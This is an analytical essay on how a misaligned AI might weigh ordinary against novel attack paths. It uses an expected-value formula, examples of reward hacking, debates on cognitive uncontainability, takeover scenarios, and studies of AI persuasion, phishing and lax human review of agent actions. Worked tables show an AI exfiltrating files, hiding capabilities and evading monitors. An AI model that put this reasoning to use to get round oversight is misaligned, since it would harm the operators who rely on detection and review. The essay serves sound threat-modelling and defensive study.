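Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, argued that AIs consider more types of solution than people do. People share norms and context that rule out many options before anyone thinks of them. An AI without those norms and context doesn't rule these options out. In one simulated soccer game, an AI learned to kick the ball out of play, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to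 bump into things learned to drive backward, because it had no bump sensors on its back. Both are small examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

In the choice rule, a broader search adds paths to the list. The best path on the longer list is worth at least as much as the best on the shorter one, and it may be one that no defender considered. But the AI still chooses a novel path only if it is worth more than the ordinary ones.

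Schneier also wrote that such discoveries require rules expressed in a form a computer can process, a definite goal, and feedback on how well the AI is doing. He expected the ambiguity of most real systems to protect them for a while. Software meets these conditions unusually well, since an AI can run a program and see whether it crashes, but an organization's habits and a guard's alertness don't. Breadth should therefore help an AI more with finding new software flaws than with finding new ways to get around people.

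In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) name four ways in which AI agents could outdo people: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Excelling at any one would make an agent useful to an attacker, and they expect agents to excel at all four eventually. They cite the company XBOW, whose AI submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months, and a US government contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 in four hours of computing. They also suggest that an attacker could look for new flaws during an operation instead of months before it. This would remove much of the delay that makes novel paths unattractive to an AI in a hurry.

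Their essay gives weaker support for expecting unfamiliar kinds of attack than Schneier's earlier one. Speed, scale and scope all let an attacker do familiar things more often. Only sophistication bears directly on novelty, and in October 2025 the three authors thought the most skilled people would probably keep an edge over AI there for the time being. Six months later, Carlini and colleagues reported the OpenBSD flaw and thousands of other serious ones, so that edge was already shrinking. But the OpenBSD flaw came from an arithmetic overflow and a missing check, both old kinds of mistake.

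There is also reason to doubt that today's models search broadly by default. Schneier's examples come mostly from simulations in which a system learned by trial and error. Language models learn first from human text, so the first ideas they produce may be the ones people write about most. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models to answer open-ended questions 50 times each and found that different models often gave very similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, although they could all have come from one, since each model gave 50.

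Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. The original paper reported that metaphors about time fell into just two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. The variety came partly from models that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. They also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers, and that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

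Metaphors are very different from computer attacks, and training that rewards whatever works may lead a model to ideas its human sources don't contain. Still, the pattern suggests that unusual ideas are present but rare, so an AI could find them by asking its copies for them or by running enough copies. An AI that stops at the first path that looks good enough will mostly stop at one that people know. How broadly it searches will then depend on whether the ordinary ideas fail.

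### Motive and the cost of failure

Mass attackers want as many machines as possible, but an AI that wants to avoid retraining, or to alter a particular record, gains nothing from a thousand unrelated machines unless it needs their computing power. Its V depends on one goal, and often on one network. If an ordinary exploit doesn't work there, the AI has more reason than a mass attacker to develop a new one, as state attackers sometimes do.

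L also changes. A criminal who tries a method that works 1% of the time on 1,000 targets can expect about ten successes and loses little from the 990 failures. An AI that tries the same method on its own operator has a 1% chance of success and may reveal its goals. Because every copy of the model has the same weights, the developers could respond to one failure by retraining or shutting down all the copies, including those that did nothing.

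A large L favors whichever path has the lowest d. That could be a new exploit or the quiet use of a legitimate account, so a large L doesn't directly favor novelty. If every path is risky enough, W is negative for all of them and the AI does best to behave.

L may also be small for an individual copy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Some agents sought out and recruited others that had little of their budget left. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and most of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they had little to lose. An AI with many copies can risk a few of them to test unproven methods if developers merely stop the copy they catch, but not if developers investigate and act on the whole model.

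### Comparing a known path with a novel one

A known path has a record of working, but defenders know about it and may watch for it, whereas nobody is watching specifically for a novel, untested path. Suppose the goal is worth V = 100. The known path succeeds with p = 0.6, has C = 1, and has a detection chance of 0.3. The novel path succeeds with p = 0.2 and has a detection chance of 0.05. The table gives W for both paths, when finding the novel path takes many resources (C = 10) and when it takes few (C = 2). The numbers are invented and only show how the terms interact.

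| Loss if caught (L) | Known path | Novel path, expensive search | Novel path, cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 29 | 5 | 13 |
| 180 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 250 | −16 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| 400 | −61 | −10 | −2 |

When search takes a lot of resources, the novel path is the best choice only if L is between 196 and 200. Below that range the AI takes the known path, and above it the AI does nothing. When search takes few resources, the range widens to 164–360. Easier search and a large loss from failure therefore make the novel path much more likely together than either does alone.

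The result depends heavily on whether anyone watches the known path. If the known path's detection chance is also 0.05, as it might be for an intruder with a valid password, the known path beats the low-effort novel path by 41 at every value of L. Defenders who watch ordinary paths closely may deter the AI altogether or push it toward a novel one, depending on how much it would lose if caught.

An AI can narrow the other gap, in p, by rehearsing, for example by trying a software exploit on a private copy of the program until it works. But it can't rehearse how the people and monitoring tools around the real system will respond. Bay and Yearick describe a similar gap between producing a right answer and recognizing it. In their analysis of 256 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. An automatic checker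 would close that gap, and a program's crash can serve as one when an AI is testing an exploit. An AI has no equivalent test for which of its hundreds of candidate paths will go unnoticed, and that may be the estimate that matters most to an AI that could lose everything by being caught.

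## Testing the argument that the best route is one nobody could list

The formula W = p·V − C − d·L can rank only paths that somebody has thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would have better paths that we haven't listed. If he is right, defenders can't estimate p, C or d for the path that matters most.

### From unpredictable moves to unrecognizable plans

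The argument starts with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict some of its moves. The article *Vingean uncertainty* points out that as a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its moves but more sure that it will win.

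The article illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue chooses at random, so each of its moves also has a 5% chance. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program probably found something the observer missed.

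An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Agents smarter than us are usually uncontainable, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less competent agent can be too, if it searches parts of a rich domain that people handle badly. Schneier's vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backward is an example.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that we don't, and its plans rely on them. Even if we saw such a plan in advance, we wouldn't recognize that it would work. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't see from a sketch how an air conditioner could cool the house, because they don't know that a gas cools when it expands.

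These conditions cause different problems for someone defending a network. If an AI is merely unpredictable, the defender has listed the weakness it will use but doesn't know which one it is. If the AI is uncontainable, the weakness may not be on the list, although the defender would understand a description of it at once. Most people can see how Apple's and Amazon's rules together left Mat Honan exposed once somebody explains it. If the AI is strongly uncontainable, the defender could read its whole plan and still approve it. An officer who had never heard of radio leaks from cipher machines would have seen no harm in an antenna across the street. Human review of such an AI's plans could therefore fail completely, even if the AI hid nothing.

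Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strong form of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare humanity's chances against a superintelligence to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment against a modern army. One reason is that the superintelligence could use science that nobody understands yet. It would also think faster, remember more and copy itself within minutes. They define superintelligence as a system smarter than humanity collectively, and Kraus notes that they were not worried about any AI that existed at the time.

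The book's online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, doesn't claim to know the route. It says that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics. The book's introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, makes a similar point about lottery tickets. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. This reasoning can support a forecast of who would win a conflict, but not of whether the winner would use a leaked password or unknown physics.

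The book's own takeover story mixes ordinary and novel methods. In Kraus's summary, an AI called Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It invents microscopic self-replicating factories only later. Kraus argues that tighter security at AI companies and laboratories might have stopped Sable at several early steps. So even a plan that ends with unknown technology may depend on steps that defenders can list.

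### Surprising moves can be ordinary

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, states the chess argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof applies only to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

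People can also use machines to make predictions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that we can't predict a superhuman program's exact moves "without machine aid". Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review of the book, observes that anyone playing a chess program could have about an even chance of winning by running their own copy and playing the moves it recommends. A company that worries about its AI could similarly ask a copy of it, or a competitor's model, to look for ways to break in.

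According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't control the other AIs reliably enough to count on their help, and that the AIs might collude with one another. This is a serious problem if we have to take the copy's word for something. It is less serious if the copy reports a flaw, because engineers can reproduce the flaw themselves. But they can't easily check whether the copy reported every flaw it found, or which one it would have used.

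A bigger problem is that the argument moves from not knowing which move a player will make to not knowing that the move exists. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move in a position, even without knowing which is best, so Deep Blue never won with a move that nobody could have listed. Winning moves don't have to look strange, either. In a passage that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess program Stockfish as defending its pieces, laying traps and exploiting gaps in its opponent's defenses. Club players try to do the same things, but less accurately.

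Defenders often need to predict only the type of path an AI would take. Suppose a network has 200 usable weaknesses, 180 of them leaked passwords, and we have no idea which one an AI would prefer. We have a 0.5% chance of guessing the exact weakness but a 90% chance of guessing its type, and changing all the leaked passwords helps whichever of them the AI would have used. Yampolskiy cites a similar result in physics by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarse level even though nobody can predict their details without running them in full.

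The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the AI's preference has nothing to do with the type of weakness. An AI that knew of a much better path would ignore all 180 passwords, just as Deep Blue passes over 19 legal moves to play the one it rates highest. But to conclude that the best path is exotic, we need a separate reason to think people have missed excellent paths.

### How much could be missing from the list

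Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments on both sides. One argument for strong uncontainability is that some domains are rich and partly unknown, such as human psychology, where newly discovered ways to exploit people have often been surprising. The other is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, so it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature.

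On the other hand, we understand some domains very well. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence of a limit on travel. If physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived here, so even the most powerful agents possible probably can't travel that fast.

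A small enough domain can contain even a superhuman player. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital says this holds only if the player can't act outside the game through the computer it runs on, such as by turning the transistors into a radio, reaching the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

The same distinction applies to computer security. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all, and better reasoning wouldn't shorten that search. But an AI might steal the key, find a mathematical weakness in the cipher, or read the key from a physical leak that the designers never considered. In well-understood domains, defenders can therefore rule out particular methods with great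 confidence, but they can rarely rule out every method. The absence of aliens helps them even less, because it is evidence about the limits of what is possible across a galaxy rather than about what might leak from a server.

Spectre and the Bell cipher machine show that experts can miss important facts about a system. They are good evidence that unlisted paths exist, but weaker evidence that an AI confined to a data center could find them. Air conditioning required several centuries of experiments, and the Bell researcher discovered the radio leak by accident.

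### Experiments take time and can attract attention

*Understanding AI* uses the book's own reasoning to make this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. If some systems are that complex, a superintelligence would also have to test its ideas about living things, battles and elections in the real world. These tests are slow and often fail.

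*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hard limits on how fast AI can learn new things about people and organizations, because experiments on them can cause social harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

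Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the objection. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the book's supplement, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people won't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster.

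They argue, however, that thinking can replace much of the testing. An AI might find the answer in existing data, design a faster test, or run many less reliable tests in parallel. It might also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. Einstein's theory of general relativity was not tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. In their view, a careful thinker could have accepted the theory before the eclipse.

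This reply is strongest where an AI can check its ideas inside a computer. Sable, the AI in the book's story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Neither proving a theorem nor rehearsing a software exploit requires a laboratory, so the objection hardly applies to new flaws of known classes.

The reply is weaker for paths that depend on unknown facts about hardware or people. Einstein could use the Mercury data because astronomers had already collected them, but an AI may have no data on how a particular building's wiring leaks signals or how its security staff react to odd requests. To find out, it has to do something people might notice, so experiments increase d as well as C in the choice rule. The AI could avoid a test by preparing for ten possibilities at once, but that would probably require more equipment or network activity. The main exception is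 an AI whose job is to run experiments, because it could hide its own tests among those its operators requested.

### Chaos limits long plans more than short attacks

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow so fast that nobody can predict the system's exact state for long. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks. If the initial error is ε and the disks have size D, prediction fails after about

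n = ln(D/ε) / ln 5

bounces. With an initial error the size of an atom, n is 12. With an error a million times larger, about a tenth of a millimeter, n is between three and four. A millionfold improvement in precision therefore adds only eight or nine bounces.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this idea to long-term strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer, because even the best forecasts eventually become no better than simple rules of thumb. They doubt that "three-dimensional chess" strategies beyond human understanding would give an AI much of an advantage. In their view, the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people with AI tools for short-term tasks.

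Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If intelligence were the key to long-term leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests another explanation, that companies trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. It concludes that chaos may make an AI's advantage smaller than people expect, but not close to zero.

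*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the chaos argument would also show that people can't make successful plans, though they can. The argument is reassuring only if people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and nobody has shown that. An agent can also control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For instance, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright. A reader commented on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that expert pinball players similarly keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

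Chaos does count against exotic plans that depend on precise prediction. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could plan that, because the chain would pass through something unpredictable. Brains may be unpredictable too. AI Impacts estimates that errors in a model of chaotic brain activity typically become large within a second, so an AI probably couldn't find the perfect manipulation by simulating its target. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These points weaken the case that an AI would find unlisted routes through human psychology, but they don't rule out ordinary phishing, which only requires some recipients to respond.

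A break-in can be very short, though. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which they group with engineering and science as fields where people can judge each piece of work on its own. An AI that exploits a new flaw sees within seconds whether the attack worked and can adjust its next step. So the chaos argument gives reason to doubt long, intricate schemes, whether or not their steps are familiar, but little reason to doubt a short attack that uses a new flaw.

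### Nearest unblocked strategy as a middle position

In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI goes directly to a path that nobody could list. Arbital's idea of a nearest unblocked strategy suggests that the AI would get there more gradually, with each prohibition pushing it a little further from what people expected.

The entry's main example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It considers giving them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every prohibited drug. It then plans to invent a drug not on the list, build a separate machine that administers heroin, pay people to administer it, and persuade people to take it voluntarily. The programmers block each plan, and for a while the AI seems well behaved. It later thinks of altering people's brains directly, but by then it is too capable for anyone to correct.

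In round i, the AI's goal is U_i and its best available option is X_i. The programmers subtract a penalty P_i for options like X_i, which gives a new goal, U_(i+1). The new goal works until the AI can consider more options. The AI then finds X_(i+1), which resembles X_i but narrowly avoids the penalty.

Arbital predicts this pattern when an AI is searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, the domain is too rich for us to list every similar option, and we can't define exactly what we value. All three conditions can hold in a network. Defenders can forbid particular actions, but they can't easily define misuse, because the same login may be legitimate one day and harmful the next.

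Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did something similar in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The rules had always allowed such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation. The organizers changed the rules so that swaps took time, and the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow it down.

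Suppose a misaligned AI agent wants to copy a confidential file out of its operator's network. The goal is worth V = 100 and the loss if caught is L = 50. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows W if the AI improves enough to reduce every value of C by 90%.

| Path | Grade | p | C | d | W | W after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token left in a shared file | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 69 | 69.9 |
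| Another token, in an old log | 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.20 | 58 | 59.8 |
| Unpatched bug in an internal tool | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.30 | 40 | 44.5 |
| New memory-safety flaw in the same tool | 2 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.20 | 15 | 28.5 |
| New class of hardware leak | 3 | 0.15 | 40 | 0.05 | −27.5 | 8.5 |

At first the AI uses the token in the shared file. If the operator revokes only that token, the AI moves to the one in the log. If the operator replaces every token, it skips to the unpatched bug. Once the operator patches the bug, it looks for a new flaw of a known class. If the operator also rewrites the tool in a memory-safe language, nothing on the list is worth trying. Closing a path never raises the W of the best remaining path, so every fix either reduces the AI's expected gain or leaves it unchanged.

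But the list changes as the AI improves. Once the AI needs 90% fewer resources, the hardware leak becomes worth trying, even though the operator has fixed everything else. If the first token were still available, the improved AI would use that instead. An AI could therefore be able to exploit a new class of weakness for a long time without revealing that ability, because easier routes were open.

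The example simplifies in two ways. First, the AI takes the best remaining path, which is often but not always the most similar one, since whatever made the blocked path attractive tends to make similar paths attractive too. Second, an operator who caught the AI using a token would probably shut the AI down, not just revoke the token. So in practice, much of the drift may happen before the AI makes any attempt, as routine security work determines which path it would try first.

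A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that no reasonable developer would build an AI that maximizes a goal minus a list of penalties. The reply is that advanced AIs will probably end up searching a rich domain for the best option, even if their designers intended something else. This dispute matters less in computer security, where it is normal to block known problems one by one.

Arbital recommends the opposite approach, letting an AI act only in ways people have actively approved. If the operator in the example let the agent connect only to two named services, the tokens would be useless for any other service, including ones the operator had forgotten. The AI would still have a route if one of those two services contained a flaw, or if the hardware leaked in a way the list of connections didn't cover.

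## Testing the argument that trust and permissions are enough

Arbital's remedy of letting an AI act only in ways people have approved works only if people check what they approve. If they don't, an AI with bad aims can ask for what it wants. It doesn't need an unlisted weakness, and perhaps doesn't need to break in. This is the best reason to expect a misaligned AI to use ordinary weaknesses.

### The insider argument

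A deployed AI agent starts with access that a human intruder spends much of an attack trying to get. An agent that manages a company's databases has a password because it needs one to do the job. Other agents read email, run commands, or write code that the company will run on its own machines. People also rely on what an agent tells them, often because checking would take as long as doing the work themselves.

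The choice rule W = p·V − C − d·L favors the access the AI already has. C is close to zero, and p is high because the agent uses the same access successfully every day. The detection chance d can be low because a harmful action may look routine. For example, deleting the wrong records takes the same command as deleting the right ones. L may also be smaller, because an operator who finds the damage may take it for a mistake, which is less likely if they find a custom-built exploit.

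Misplaced trust is harder to fix than a missing patch. An operator can withdraw permissions the agent doesn't need, but withdrawing one it does need means giving up the work that depends on it.

Some companies have already given AI systems a lot of access. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. This isn't evidence that Claude misbehaved, but an AI in that position that wanted to plant a harmful change would already have access to the codebase and would only have to get the change past review.

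### Three accounts of catastrophe by ordinary means

The insider argument is about how an AI could harm one organization. Other writers have described how AIs could take control of a whole society with little or no unknown technology.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines AIs that are only about as capable as skilled people but coordinate against humanity. Their strength comes from their numbers. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. The AIs' main problem is that people could shut down the servers, so they need a "headquarters" where people can't or won't do that.

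*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two failures. In the first, AIs get very good at whatever is easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes rather than preventing crime. In the second, training produces some AIs that want influence for its own sake. These AIs score well in training because doing a good job helps them gain influence, and any test for good behavior rewards them for appearing well behaved.

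*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US economic output, for instance, pays for labor, and those wages fund much of the spending that guides what companies produce. If AI does the work, people lose that influence even if nobody intends it.

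| Account | Step | Weakness it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Companies run huge numbers of AIs and give them important work | Permissions broader than anyone can supervise |
| | AIs exploit holes in a company's servers and fake evidence that they are doing their jobs | Software flaws, and monitoring that runs on the same servers |
| | They persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and property for them | Human trust and fear, and sellers who don't check who the real customer is |
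| | From there they earn money, develop weapons and take over other computers and robots | Widespread software flaws, and a lack of defenses against new weapons |
| Christiano, first failure | Organizations reward AIs for meeting measurable targets | Targets that only approximate what people want |
| | AIs hide the problems, and attempts at reform rely on similar targets | Reliance on figures that the AIs can influence |
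| Christiano, second failure | Influence-seeking AIs earn trust by being useful | Trust based on behavior under observation |
| | People automate police forces, bureaucracies and armies | Excessive permissions with no manual fallback |
| | Many systems fail together after a shock, or leaders find that the systems ignore their orders | Dependence on many similar systems at once |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms replace workers to keep up with competitors | None in the security sense, because the owners authorize it |
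| | AIs produce more of what people read, watch and talk to | Little experience with new kinds of manipulation |
| | States live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens | Political influence that rests on the state's need for people |

Most of these steps use trust or permissions, but the accounts support the ordinary position to different degrees. Karnofsky's last step may include inventing weapons, which goes well beyond using leaked passwords. A commenter on Christiano's essay complains that readers wrongly leave robot armies out of his scenarios, in which the AIs would end up with military force that people couldn't overcome. But in Christiano's version, people may have handed over much of that force. The account by Kulveit and colleagues could happen even if every AI did what its developers intended. It therefore supports the claim that society could lose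 control through authorized steps, but it is little evidence about which path a misaligned AI would choose.

All three accounts assume that people will believe AIs and delegate to them without checking much. Researchers have started to measure both.

### How well AI persuades people

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 1,242 people, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions with a reward for accuracy. Many of them chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did.

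Those figures overstate the effect of deception, because people who took the quiz alone were already wrong about 30% of the time. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and human deception by 8.

That Claude model dates from 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and shifted opinions by 8.3 points. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

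The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, with about 50 words per reply instead of nearly 300. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information an AI can deliver. An AI at work usually isn't limited in this way, since its operators want long reports quickly. Even the restricted AI tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

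*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) concluded that language models can be as persuasive as people, but that their success depends strongly on how they are deployed. An average across experiments is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular office.

### AI-written phishing

Phishing experiments measure something closer to a real security failure, because they record whether people click. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested personalized emails on 101 people. The click rate was 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% in the control group.

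A much larger field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates. It targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. AI models running on the researchers' own machines searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personalized email for about $0.03. About 10% of the recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each email, 24 of 99 recipients clicked.

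The 10% could be too high for a real attack, because the university let the emails through its spam filter, or too low, because it had told staff to expect phishing. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, predicts that more powerful models will do better. The human result also suggests room for improvement, because the researcher had the same information as the AI.

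Even a 10% click rate can be enough. If an attacker needs only one click and the recipients decide independently, 20 emails give an 88% chance of success.

These emails came from outside accounts. A deployed AI wouldn't have to impersonate a colleague, and it might know far more about its target than a web search would turn up. But months of working with an AI could also make people better at noticing an odd request, and neither experiment tested that.

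### How closely people check an AI's work

Often an AI doesn't need to persuade anyone, because nobody reads the request closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% did so. Reviewing the code may not reveal an action such as reading a file of passwords, which may leave no trace there. Without close review, 21% often approved reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% often approved using the internet or outside tools.

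In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line code review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so the most autonomous agents may get the least scrutiny. These results are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not intend the sample to be representative.

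*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. When the system asked for permission, people approved 40% to 67% of these extra actions, depending on which of three permission systems they used.

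One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. Without it, the range is 32% to 61%. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people less careful.

Fatigue is part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

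A made-up example shows how gaps in review combine. Suppose developers closely read half of an AI's code changes and catch 60% of the well-hidden problems in the changes they read. A harmful change then gets through 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. If the developers read every change closely, 40% of harmful changes would still get through.

### Warned people are harder to persuade

People who expect manipulation may resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people's views moved by about 8 points out of 100. The warning cut that change by about 48%, to roughly 4 points.

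In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected a wrong answer it was defending, and 60.5% afterward. There was no such drop with human partners. An AI that people catch defending a wrong answer once may therefore lose more trust than a person would.

Warnings don't always work, though. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't seem to be enough to make people aware of how a chatbot was influencing them. An employee who ignored everything an AI said would also lose the benefit of its good advice. Quiz takers whose Claude partner argued for the right answers got 82% of them right, compared with 70% for people working alone. And an AI that lied very rarely would give the employee few reasons to start ignoring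 it.

An AI that can choose among many targets needs only one of them to be careless. If a warning cuts the click rate from 10% to 5%, 20 emails still have a 64% chance of getting at least one click. But recipients can also report the email, and if each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is also 64%. The objection is therefore strongest when the AI has to convince one particular person who expects deception, such as a security officer who must approve a transfer of the model's weights.

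### Defenders watch ordinary paths

Besides looking for known weaknesses, defenders can record every command an AI runs and every message it sends, so they can watch it more closely than they could a human employee. An operator who does this well could raise d enough to eliminate an insider's advantage.

However, noticing a bad action doesn't always stop it. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer decided which actions needed a person's approval. It escalated all seven of the extra actions, and people approved 46% of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A misaligned AI could carry out either kind of attack from inside the system.

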